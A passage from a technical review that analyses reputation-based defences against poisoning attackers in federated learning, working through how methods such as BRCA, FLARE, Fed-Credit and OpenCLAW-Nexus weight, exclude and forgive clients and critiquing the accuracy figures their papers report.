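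The other honest clients are affected too. The table shows the weights of five honest clients with nearly equal credibilities without the subtraction, with it, and with it when an attacker with credibility 0.10 joins the round. The weights leave out the small equal share.

| Credibility before subtraction | No subtraction | Subtraction, no attacker | Subtraction, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19.1% | 0% | 19.0% |
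| 0.92 | 19.6% | 10% | 19.5% |
| 0.94 | 20.0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| 0.96 | 20.4% | 30% | 20.5% |
| 0.98 | 20.9% | 40% | 21.0% |

Like a cut at the mean, the rule penalizes honest clients lightly during an attack and heavily when there is none. The worst attacker also reduces the penalty on the next-worst. A second attacker with a credibility of 0.50 keeps about 9% of the weight, because the server subtracts only 0.10.

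Memory gives a client no protection in the first rounds. Every client starts with a credibility of 1, so after one round the credibilities are

$$0.9 + 0.1\,S_i - (0.9 + 0.1\,S_{\min}) = 0.1\,(S_i - S_{\min}).$$

The initial value cancels out, and the weights in round 2 depend almost entirely on one round's scores. After that, the difference between two clients' credibilities is a moving average of the difference between their scores. An old difference loses half its effect in about seven rounds, so a client that was lowest by chance soon recovers. A client with rare data may stay lowest, partly because the server compares it with a global model to which the client contributed almost nothing.

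Chen and colleagues report that when attackers were present, the credibilities of honest clients converged to the same value, well above the attackers'. Without attackers, one honest client must have a credibility of zero. Losing that client seems to have done little harm in their tests, where accuracy stayed within one percentage point of plain averaging.

### FLARE's steps up and down

FLARE makes reputation easier to lose than to gain. Younesi and colleagues start each client at 0.5, add 0.05 after a round of good behaviour and subtract 0.15 after a suspicious one, with limits at 0 and 1. If the server catches every attack and a client attacks in a share $a$ of its rounds, its reputation stays level when

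$$0.05\,(1-a) = 0.15\,a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a = \tfrac14.$$

A malicious client can therefore attack in one round out of four without losing reputation over time, or in every second round if the server catches only half of the attacks.

The "adaptive" attacker in the FLARE experiments attacks 30% of the time, just above this limit. Even if the server catches every attack, the attacker's score falls by an average of only 0.01 per round it takes part in. With a threshold of 0.5, the score takes about 25 such rounds to fall from 0.5 to the exclusion level of 0.25. The server selects 10 of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds, so a typical client takes part about 20 times. If these steps were FLARE's only protection, training would usually end before the server excluded the attacker.

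But it is unclear what effect the steps have, because FLARE's pseudocode recalculates each participating client's reputation from its three component scores in every round, overwriting the value that the steps produced. The steps might still influence which clients the server selects. The consistency and behaviour scores also carry over some information from earlier rounds.

Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE without "reputation decay", with 20% of clients attacking. Removing it lowered accuracy on MNIST by 7.8 percentage points under the adaptive attack and by 4.4 to 5.4 points under label flipping, random noise and enlarged updates. This would be expected if memory helps mainly against attackers that change their behaviour. The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 6.8 points under the adaptive attack and 6.6 under enlarged updates. On SVHN, a set of photographed house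 numbers, accuracy fell more under enlarged updates than under the adaptive attack.

### False exclusions that add up

Carrying scores over reduces errors only if the errors are independent from round to round. If a server wrongly flags each honest client in a random 20% of rounds, all their reputations end up at about the same level, and their relative weights don't change. If it flags the same few clients each time because their data is rare, their low scores accumulate and the mistake becomes harder to reverse.

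Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, studied how clients' reputations depend on the filter used to exclude them. They first recorded how often several filters excluded honest clients and attackers, then simulated the resulting reputations. Honest clients' reputations averaged around 0.80 with filters that dropped about a quarter of honest clients, and 0.65 with a median-based filter that dropped 47% of them. Attackers' reputations ended below 0.10 in both cases.

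The simulation draws each honest client's exclusions independently at the filter's average rate, which assumes that all honest clients are equally likely to be excluded. Suppose a filter drops 25% of honest clients each round. If it excludes them at random, every honest client passes in about 75% of rounds. If it always excludes the same quarter, those clients never pass and the others always do. The average pass rate is 75% in both cases, so one can't tell from an average reputation of 0.80 whether some honest clients have lost all influence. Bouchiha and Blanc warn that a defence can preserve accuracy and still treat the discarded clients unfairly.

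Permanent blocking greatly increases the difference between random and repeated errors. Under AFA's rule with Beta(2, 2), an honest client flagged in a random 20% of rounds has a 0.03% chance of being flagged in all of its first five rounds. A client flagged in 80% of rounds has a 33% chance, and the server will almost certainly block it eventually.

This is also why a server couldn't simply add AFA's counter to BRCA. In the earlier example, ten honest clients have losses from 0.5 to 1.4, and BRCA keeps only the best three on the loss test. If the losses stayed the same, the server would block the other seven after the fifth round. It would then standardise the losses of the remaining three, and only the best of them would pass. The other two would have five good verdicts each, so the server would take 13 more rounds to block them, leaving only one of the ten honest clients after round 18.

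Excluding clients that score below the mean would be risky too if AFA's blocking rule were applied, even with purely random errors. If each honest client were flagged in half of the rounds, the rule would block about 3% of them after five rounds and 8% after ten. Permanent blocking makes sense only with a filter that rarely flags honest clients when there is no attack.

Selecting clients by reputation creates another feedback loop, because a client that isn't selected can't improve its record. Bouchiha and Blanc's own design also lets reputation influence the filter. It blends each update with those of its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours with a high reputation. It then keeps the blended updates that lie closest together and raises the reputation of the clients it keeps.

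At the end of a training task, the same design applies a version of the mean cut-off to reputations. If a client's score for the task is at least the mean of all existing reputations, its old reputation keeps a large weight. If the score is lower, the server gives more weight to the new score. With 14 honest clients at 0.80 and six attackers at 0.08, the mean is 0.58 and every honest client is above it. With no attackers, the mean is 0.80, and roughly half of the honest clients may be below it. A low score only makes a client's reputation change faster, which is milder than exclusion.

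### Attackers that behave well first

An attacker can also exploit scores that carry over by sending honest updates until it has a good reputation, then attacking. Suppose FLARE's steps alone determined reputation and the threshold stayed at 0.5. Ten good rounds would raise a client's reputation from 0.5 to 1. The client could then attack four times in a row at full weight, a fifth time at 80% and a sixth at 50% before the server excluded it. BRCA doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't reward good behaviour.

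Discounting old verdicts limits the damage they can do. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without a central server, in which participants test one another's updates. At least three evaluators check whether an update improves accuracy on separate parts of a public dataset, and they decide by majority vote. The system counts good and bad verdicts much as AFA does, but multiplies both counts by 0.95 in every round before adding the new verdict. A participant's reputation is the share of good verdicts in these discounted counts.

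Discounting old evidence keeps the sum of the two counts from exceeding about 20. Even a participant with a long perfect record sees its reputation fall below 0.5 after 14 bad verdicts in a row. Without the discount, it would take about 100 bad verdicts to cancel 100 good ones. The discount also lets an attacker recover quickly, since 14 good verdicts bring a reputation of zero back above 0.5.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't analysed attackers that first build up a reputation. This gap matters because their system weights each update by dataset size and past reputation, without checking the update itself. A trusted participant's first harmful update therefore enters the average at full weight. The other participants then vote on whether to accept the new model, which may catch an attack that clearly lowers accuracy. AFA and the method from Sheikhi and colleagues also test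 the current update, so they don't rely on past behaviour alone.

The discounted counts also take time to become useful. In a test with 1,000 participants, 20% of them unreliable, the reputations of reliable and unreliable participants separated after about 50 rounds. Those of reliable participants rose above 0.85, and those of unreliable ones fell below 0.40. During the first 50 of the 100 rounds, the method performed about as well as FedAvg. The reported 0.40 is odd because the unreliable participants failed in only 40% of rounds, so the paper's formula would put their reputation near 0.6.

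Even after the groups separate, weighting by reputation leaves attackers with some influence. If 20% of participants have a reputation of 0.40 and the rest have 0.85, and all hold equal amounts of data, the first group still supplies about 11% of the new model. With 20% of participants reversing their updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.6%, compared with 77.3% without an attack. The best competing method without a central server reached 71.4%, and Jia and colleagues call their lead over it modest.

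A late attack can also damage the reputations of honest clients. Bouchiha and Blanc had 6 of 20 clients start a backdoor attack at round 0, 30 or 60. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, excluded 7% of honest clients when the attack began at round 0 and 26% when it began at round 60. The rate for Bouchiha and Blanc's own filter rose from 0% to 13%. They suggest that late attackers had more time to blend in.

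The explanation for Multi-Krum is simpler. The server kept 13 of the 20 clients in every round, whether or not there was an attack. When it caught all six attackers, it also dropped one of the 14 honest clients, or 7%. In a round without an attack, all 20 clients were honest, and it still had to drop seven, or 35%. If 60 of 100 rounds have no attack, the average is 24%, close to the measured 26%. Honest clients would have collected many undeserved bad verdicts before the attack started.

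### Recovery after a bad verdict

The rules differ in how they treat newcomers and how easily they forgive:

| Method | Starting reputation | How the past fades | Recovery after bad verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | 0.5 | It doesn't | Gradual, but impossible after a block |
| Fed-Credit | Same as everyone else | 10% per round | Possible if similarity to the global model rises |
| FLARE (steps only) | 0.5 | Fixed steps | Three good rounds for each bad one |
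| Rahmati and Rahmati | 1 | 10% per round | Possible, but the server selects the client less often |
| OpenCLAW-Nexus | 0.5 | 5% per round | 14 good verdicts to get from 0 to above 0.5 |

Rahmati and Rahmati fill 70% of the places in each round with the clients that have the highest reputations, and choose the other 30% at random from the rest so that new clients can join and wrongly flagged ones can return. In the experiments, the server selects 20 of 50 clients per round, 14 by reputation and six at random from the other 36, so a client with a low reputation takes part in about one round in six.

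A client's reputation recovers slowly because each new value is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest score. In the paper's test, honest clients stayed above 0.85. A client that starts from 0.3 and gets perfect scores needs 15 rounds of participation to get back to that level. At a participation rate of one round in six, that takes about 90 of the 100 training rounds. An honest client that the server misjudges early on could spend most of the training at a reduced weight.

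The same slowness is useful against attackers. Rahmati and Rahmati report that the server identified attackers within 15 to 20 rounds and that the attackers' reputations fell below 0.3 by round 30. Some attackers sent honest updates around rounds 40 to 50 but regained only part of their reputation. These results warrant caution because the paper's masking hides from the server the updates it has to score.

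A reformed attacker and an honest client that had a run of bad luck can have identical records, so no fixed speed of recovery suits both if the server sees only the verdicts on them. A client with rare but valid data may not recover under any of these rules, since its next update will look unusual again. Younesi and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Rejoining under a new identity

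A bad reputation deters an attacker only if the attacker can't get rid of it. An attacker that AFA has blocked could register again under a new identity and start with a mean of 0.5 and no bad verdicts. Under Rahmati and Rahmati's rule, it would start at 1, above the honest clients that have been taking part, and could immediately compete for the places reserved for the most trusted clients. FLARE avoids the problem by assuming that clients can't forge identities, which is reasonable for a group of hospitals that know one another but less so for an app that anyone can install.

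A low starting reputation would make new identities less valuable, but would also penalise honest newcomers. Jia and colleagues start everyone at 0.5, so an unreliable participant whose reputation would otherwise be 0.40 still gains by rejoining under a new identity. To compensate, they bar new identities from coordinating the averaging and from the most important votes for 100 cycles. The rule as described doesn't stop newcomers from sending updates, so an attacker could still use new identities to poison the model.

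In a test that added 300 fake identities to 1,000 honest participants, voting weighted by reputation made the right decision about whether to accept a new model 84.2% of the time. The figure was 62.8% when each new identity had to solve a computational puzzle instead, and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. If fake identities have a reputation of 0.5 and honest participants have 0.85, the fake identities hold about 15% of the total voting weight, compared with 23% if every vote counts equally. That advantage depends on honest participants having already built up their reputations, so the system would be much less protected against an attacker who adds many fake identities at the start.

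## What the experiments show about accuracy

BRCA was more accurate than every defence Zhai and colleagues compared it with, by up to 35 percentage points over the best of them. However, their figures don't show that its credibility scores caused the improvement. BRCA also trains the global model on images that the clients share, which none of the other defences do, and this step may account for its whole lead over the older detector.

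### BRCA on CIFAR-10

In the main test, all ten clients take part in every round and two of them attack. Zhai and colleagues divide the data so that each client holds one, two, five or all ten of the classes. The table shows accuracy under the same-value attack, where "Abnormal" is the 2019 autoencoder detector from Li and colleagues:

| Classes per client | No defence | Trimmed mean | Krum | Geometric median | Abnormal | BRCA |
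|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.178 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.483 | 0.619 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.644 | 0.691 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.696 | 0.705 | 0.690 | 0.713 |

BRCA's results under the other two attacks are within half a point of these, except that sign flipping lowers its accuracy to 0.426 when each client has one class.

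Krum's accuracy depends on how many classes the selected client holds, because it adopts a single client's model in each round. For example, a model trained only on cats classifies every image as a cat, which gives 10% accuracy.

The trimmed mean's failure is more suspicious. With evenly mixed data, a server that drops the two highest and two lowest values of each weight should remove the values from two attackers that send 5 for every weight. Zhai and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's complexity, but the server may have trimmed too little. In the Fed-Credit experiments, which also have ten clients, the trimmed mean reached 69.1% accuracy on evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data with one constant-value attacker and 18.5% with two, as one would expect if the server dropped one value at each end.

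When each client holds one class, the two attackers also hold the only examples of their classes. If the same two clients attack throughout and the server excludes them, accuracy cannot exceed 0.8 under any defence. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by adding two Byzantine clients to ten honest ones and leaving the honest clients' data unchanged.

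BRCA's accuracy of 0.529 shows that the server can't have relied on the same three or four clients throughout. Each class makes up a tenth of the test images, so the model must have learned at least six classes, and at least six clients must have contributed them.

Zhai and colleagues don't report accuracy without an attack, so Abnormal's accuracy of 0.178 may be low because it missed attackers, because it dropped honest clients, or because averaging single-class models works badly in this set-up even when every client is honest.

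### How much data the clients share

Zhai and colleagues varied the share of data that clients give the server, with two classes per client. Averaged over the three attacks, accuracy rose at every step, but by less each time:

| Increase in sharing rate | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain per extra 1% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| 3% to 5% | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 5% to 7% | 0.97 | 0.49 |
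| 7% to 10% | 0.92 | 0.31 |

They conclude that sharing 1% is enough for a large improvement. The main comparison in the journal version uses a sharing rate of 5%, or 250 images per client. If the gains in the table are percentage points, BRCA's average accuracy with two classes per client would fall from 0.621 at 5% to about 0.589 at 1%, which is still about eight points above Abnormal's average of 0.508.

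This test doesn't include a rate of zero. BRCA needs shared images for its own-data test, but a server could use them only for scoring and skip the training step. That comparison would show how much the scores contribute.

### Where the lead over Abnormal comes from

Zhai and colleagues report how many points of accuracy the unified update (the extra training on shared data) adds for each attack and each division of the data. The next table shows these gains beside BRCA's lead over Abnormal. All columns except the last come from the preprint.

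| Attack | Classes per client | BRCA | Abnormal | BRCA's lead (points) | Gain credited to the unified update | BRCA's lead in the journal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value | 1 | 0.529 | 0.178 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| | 2 | 0.619 | 0.483 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| | 5 | 0.691 | 0.644 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| | 10 | 0.713 | 0.690 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 0.527 | 0.179 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 35.1 |
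| | 2 | 0.623 | 0.518 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| | 5 | 0.692 | 0.662 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| | 10 | 0.715 | 0.684 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Sign flipping | 1 | 0.426 | 0.177 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| | 2 | 0.621 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| | 5 | 0.686 | 0.658 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| | 10 | 0.718 | 0.688 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

In the preprint, the two columns agree in all twelve cases. Taken literally, this means that BRCA without the unified update is exactly as accurate as Abnormal:

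$$\text{BRCA without the step} = \text{BRCA} - \text{gain} = \text{Abnormal}$$

The credibility scores would then add nothing to what the older detector achieves.

Such exact agreement is hard to believe, because even two equally good methods vary from one training run to the next. If their accuracies typically differed by half a point, the chance of all twelve pairs agreeing to a tenth of a point would be less than one in a trillion. More likely, Zhai and colleagues used the same twelve numbers for both sets of results. They may have calculated the gains against Abnormal, in which case the gains combine the effect of the unified update with the effect of the scores. Or Abnormal's column may contain the results for BRCA without the step, in which case the preprint has no results for Abnormal. Under any of these explanations, the results provide no evidence that combining two scores improves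 accuracy over the older detector.

In the journal version, Zhai and colleagues changed ten of Abnormal's twelve accuracies but kept the stated gains. The gains still match the accuracies in only two cases, both with one class per client. If the new accuracies and the old gains are both right, BRCA without the unified update beats Abnormal by 0 to 1.0 points when the data is skewed, averaging 0.4, and is 0.8 to 2.6 points worse when the data is evenly mixed. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the paper does not show how much results vary between runs.

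The journal version has other errors that make it hard to rely on such small differences. Five of the losses it lists for BRCA are accuracies. It also reports ten passes of server training per round, while the preprint reports one. Yet eleven of the twelve BRCA accuracies are identical in the two versions, and the other differs by 0.002. Both versions probably describe the same runs, and one of them gives the wrong number of passes.

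Both versions also plot BRCA's accuracy with and without the unified update, but the text gives only the gains. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the update helps most when each client's data covers few classes. This is plausible whichever explanation is right, given how much data sharing helped in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which had no attackers.

Giving Abnormal the same training step would show how much the scores matter. Measuring the accuracy of a model trained only on the shared images would also help. The eight honest clients supply 2,000 of these images at a rate of 5%.

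### Better detection without better accuracy

The paper's separate evidence on detection favours BRCA more clearly, because BRCA's adaptive autoencoder ended training with a lower detection loss than Abnormal's fixed one.

It is hard to say how large this improvement is. To turn detection scores into probabilities, Zhai and colleagues subtract the round's mean from each score and apply the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with eight identical honest clients and two obvious attackers, the raw scores are 2.72 and 0.018, and the mean is 2.18. This gives each honest client only a 0.63 probability of being honest, and each attacker 0.10. The average loss is therefore 0.39, even though the detector has separated the two groups perfectly. A useless detector that gives every client a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

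The measure also doesn't account for the mean cut-off. Two detectors can have different losses but exclude the same clients, in which case the new global model is the same. This could explain how BRCA's detector improved without a visible effect on accuracy. The test covers only the autoencoder, not the own-data test or the combined score.

### The 2019 detector on its own test

The Abnormal detector performed much better in the original experiments by Li and colleagues, which used FEMNIST, a dataset with 62 kinds of character and 3,500 writers. Six of the 20 clients in each round flipped the sign of their weights, added noise, or trained to increase their loss. With the mean score as its cutoff, the detector nearly matched the accuracy of federated averaging without attacks, and under sign flipping it beat the geometric median by at least ten percentage points.

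The FEMNIST test favours a mean cut-off in two ways. With 30% attackers, the mean is usually well above the honest clients' scores. The writers also have different handwriting but mostly write the same characters, so the server can exclude several of them without losing a class. Abnormal's success on FEMNIST is good evidence that a mean cut-off can work against a large group of obvious attackers when the honest clients have similar data, but that success doesn't carry over to strong label skew. In the BRCA experiments, Abnormal reached about 0.69 when every client held all ten classes and 0.18 when each held one.

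### Fed-Credit's claimed gains

Chen and colleagues report that Fed-Credit, which weights clients by a running credibility score, improved on the state of the art by 19.5% and 14.5%. Both figures are for skewed CIFAR-10 data with four of ten clients training on false labels. In the pairwise attack, each class gets the label of one particular other class, and in the symmetric attack the false labels are spread over all the other classes. The paper's own results show a smaller lead:

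| Defence | Pairwise attack | Symmetric attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fed-Credit | 66.8% | 66.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Krum | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Geometric median | 49.9% | 52.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Plain averaging | 47.9% | 55.1% |

Fed-Credit beat Multi-Krum, the best alternative, by 4.5 and 4.2 points. The claimed gains are closer to its leads over weaker methods, such as 18.9 points over plain averaging in the pairwise attack and 14.4 over the coordinate-wise median in the symmetric one. A lead of four points when 40% of clients are attackers is still a good result, especially as using Fed-Credit doesn't require knowing how many attackers there are.

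Against cruder attacks, Fed-Credit had little advantage over simple robust rules. With two sign-flipping attackers and skewed data, it reached 69.4% accuracy and the geometric median reached 68.9%. With three clients sending constants, the coordinate-wise median scored 67.4% and Fed-Credit 66.4%. The skew was mild. Without attackers, plain averaging scored 68.6% on the skewed data and 69.0% on the evenly mixed data, so these results don't show how accurate Fed-Credit would be with clients that hold only one or two classes.

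Fed-Credit was more accurate on CIFAR-10 with one attacker than with none, even though it had one fewer honest client to learn from. Its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.3 points higher in all six tests where one client sent constants, random numbers or flipped weights. One would expect this from the rule of subtracting the lowest credibility, which penalises honest clients more when nobody is attacking. On MNIST, accuracy barely changed.

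### Crude attacks

Most of these attacks are not designed to look like normal updates, and newer papers often use similar ones. In *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, Yang and Imam (2025) test a version of Krum that estimates the number of attackers. Up to 48 of their 100 clients are Byzantine, but these clients only send large random numbers, add noise or train on false labels.

Crude attacks can greatly reduce accuracy. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, found that random noise and sign flipping were among the most harmful attacks on CIFAR-10. Averaged over all the defences, accuracy was 71.2% without an attack, 50.3% under noise and 54.2% under sign flipping. It was 70.1% under "A Little is Enough" (ALIE), an attack designed to evade detection.

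These averages include defences that hardly filter crude attacks at all, so they are a poor guide to what would defeat a good detector. The benchmark also uses a weak form of ALIE. The attackers calculate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for each weight $j$, and all send

$$\mu_j - z\,\sigma_j.$$

The standard formula chooses $z$ so that the attackers and the honest clients with even lower values together form a majority. This can drag the median towards the attackers. With $n$ clients and $f$ attackers, $z$ is the point below which a normal distribution has a proportion

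$$\frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}$$

of its values. For 100 clients with 20 attackers, this proportion is 0.61 and $z$ is 0.29. For ten clients with two attackers, as in BRCA's CIFAR-10 test, it is exactly one half and $z$ is zero. The attackers would send the honest mean, which is harmless. Adding standard ALIE to that test would therefore have proved nothing. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that $z$ needs manual tuning to make the attack stronger.

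A small $z$ makes the attackers look better than honest clients. If the honest values for each weight vary independently, a typical honest update is about $\sigma\sqrt p$ from the mean in a model with $p$ weights, while an ALIE update is only $z\sigma\sqrt p$ away. With $z=0.29$, its squared distance is 8% of the honest average. Suppose a server scores clients by this squared distance and excludes those above the round's mean. With 20% attackers, the cut-off is

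$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.08\approx 0.82$$

times the honest average. All the attackers pass, and an average honest client doesn't.

BRCA might do better here because it tests each client's model on images that client has shared. Under label skew, each client has only a few classes, and a model close to the average of all the clients' models probably fits those classes worse than the client's own model would. An ALIE attacker submitting such a model could therefore get a poor verification score, unless it chose its shared images to suit the attack. Zhai and colleagues didn't test this.

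### FLARE against imitation

Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE, the reputation method with soft exclusion, against a stronger version of ALIE. They also designed an attack called statistical mimicry, which mixes the attacker's honest update with a synthetic one and adds a small push in the same direction every round. The table shows the F1 scores they report for detection after 200 rounds, and the model's final loss on CIFAR-10:

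| Attack | F1, MNIST | F1, SVHN | F1, CIFAR-10 | Loss, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 1.49 |
| Random noise | 0.939 | 0.885 | 0.784 | 1.50 |
| Attacks 30% of the time | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.787 | 1.50 |
| Statistical mimicry | 0.826 | 0.511 | 0.71 | 1.60 |
| ALIE | 0.863 | 0.226 | 0.293 | 3.85 |

FLARE handles the crude attacks well but fails against ALIE on the two harder datasets. The F1 scores may measure how well the model classifies images rather than how well FLARE detects attackers. With 20% attackers, they have the same digits as the model's accuracy under ALIE (86.3%, 22.6% and 29.3%), and the paper also reports high F1 scores without an attack, when there is nobody to detect. Either way, the defence failed, because a loss of 3.85 is far worse than the 2.30 of a model that guesses at random.

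The attack's strength helps explain the failure. Younesi and colleagues set it between 1.5 and 3. If the units are the same, that is at least five times the standard value for 100 clients. FLARE's anomaly score does not penalise standardised distances of up to 2.5, so an attacker with a strength of 2 probably gets a perfect score.

In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, Jia and colleagues report 67.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% ALIE attackers, compared with 58.4% for Krum. They attribute the lead to reputations that identify slightly harmful participants over many rounds. This result can't be compared directly with FLARE's 29.3% because the models and attack strengths differ.

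### Attackers that know the defence

In a more demanding test, the attacker adapts to the defence. One common choice is inner product manipulation (IPM), in which attackers send the average of the honest clients' updates multiplied by a negative number. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), the attackers try a range of multipliers in each round and use the one that moves the server's result furthest from that average.

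*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tests a defence that weights clients by trust against an adaptive attacker, who runs each candidate update through a copy of the whole defence before choosing one. A large update would do more harm but receive little trust, so a moderate one can have more influence. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack did about as much damage as the ordinary one, and the attackers' weight stayed near zero apart from brief spikes. On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy gap was larger and the spikes were more frequent, but the attackers' weight stayed below their share of the clients.

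This is encouraging for trust-weighted defences, but the attacker could change the size of its update but not its direction, and the test lasted only 50 rounds. Other defences have done worse. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the test accuracy of the BackdoorIndicator detector fell from 0.81 without an attack to 0.48 under an adaptive attack.

Nobody appears to have tested BRCA this way. The benchmark from Zhang and colleagues doesn't include it or any other autoencoder detector. The closest method it covers is FLTrust, which weights clients by their agreement with trusted data and excludes only those whose updates point away from it. FLTrust had the best average accuracy against attacks on the updates, at 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.4% and 57.2% for plain averaging. With skewed data, Zhang and colleagues found that almost no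 other defence remained effective. FLTrust's success supports the use of credibility scores, but it isn't evidence for excluding clients below the mean.

FLTrust's results vary widely between papers. In the Fed-Credit experiments, it reached only about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any attack, more than 20 percentage points below plain averaging. Chen and colleagues say it converged slowly. A new method's lead may therefore depend on how carefully the researchers tuned the methods it is compared with.

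The 2026 paper on projected penalty-gradient tracking has a good procedure for tuning and comparing methods. It gives every method six candidate settings, chooses among them using runs without an attack and runs under the IPM and ALIE attacks, and then fixes the choice. The final tests include two attacks not used in tuning, and the main comparison repeats each run with 20 random seeds.

### How many attackers to expect

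In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) think the usual tests make attackers too powerful by assuming that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious and that a fixed number attack in every round. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four picked in nearly every round. They also doubt that attackers can see honest updates before sending their own, since waiting for the slowest client could make them miss the deadline. The attackers in the *OpenCLAW-Nexus* test don't need to see those updates, because they estimate the honest statistics from their own normal training.

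Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that several attacks that had seemed consistently strong became unreliable under more realistic limits. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed, only three offer Krum or a similar defence, and the other 11 list no protection against poisoned updates.

If attackers are rare, a defence's accuracy in ordinary rounds matters more than its accuracy under heavy attack. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* provides such figures for several detectors. Since every client is honest when there is no attack, detection accuracy should equal the share of honest clients the server keeps:

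| Defence | Detection accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | 0.85 |
| SafeFL-ML (the paper's own method) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| FLTrust | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| FLDetector | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| DeepSight | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| FLAME | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Every defence in the table made the model less accurate. Defences that dropped more honest clients generally lost more accuracy, but DeepSight dropped none and still lost ten points, so false exclusions explain only part of the loss. BRCA's published results include no equivalent figure, although its formula implies that it excludes at least one honest client in almost every round without an attack.
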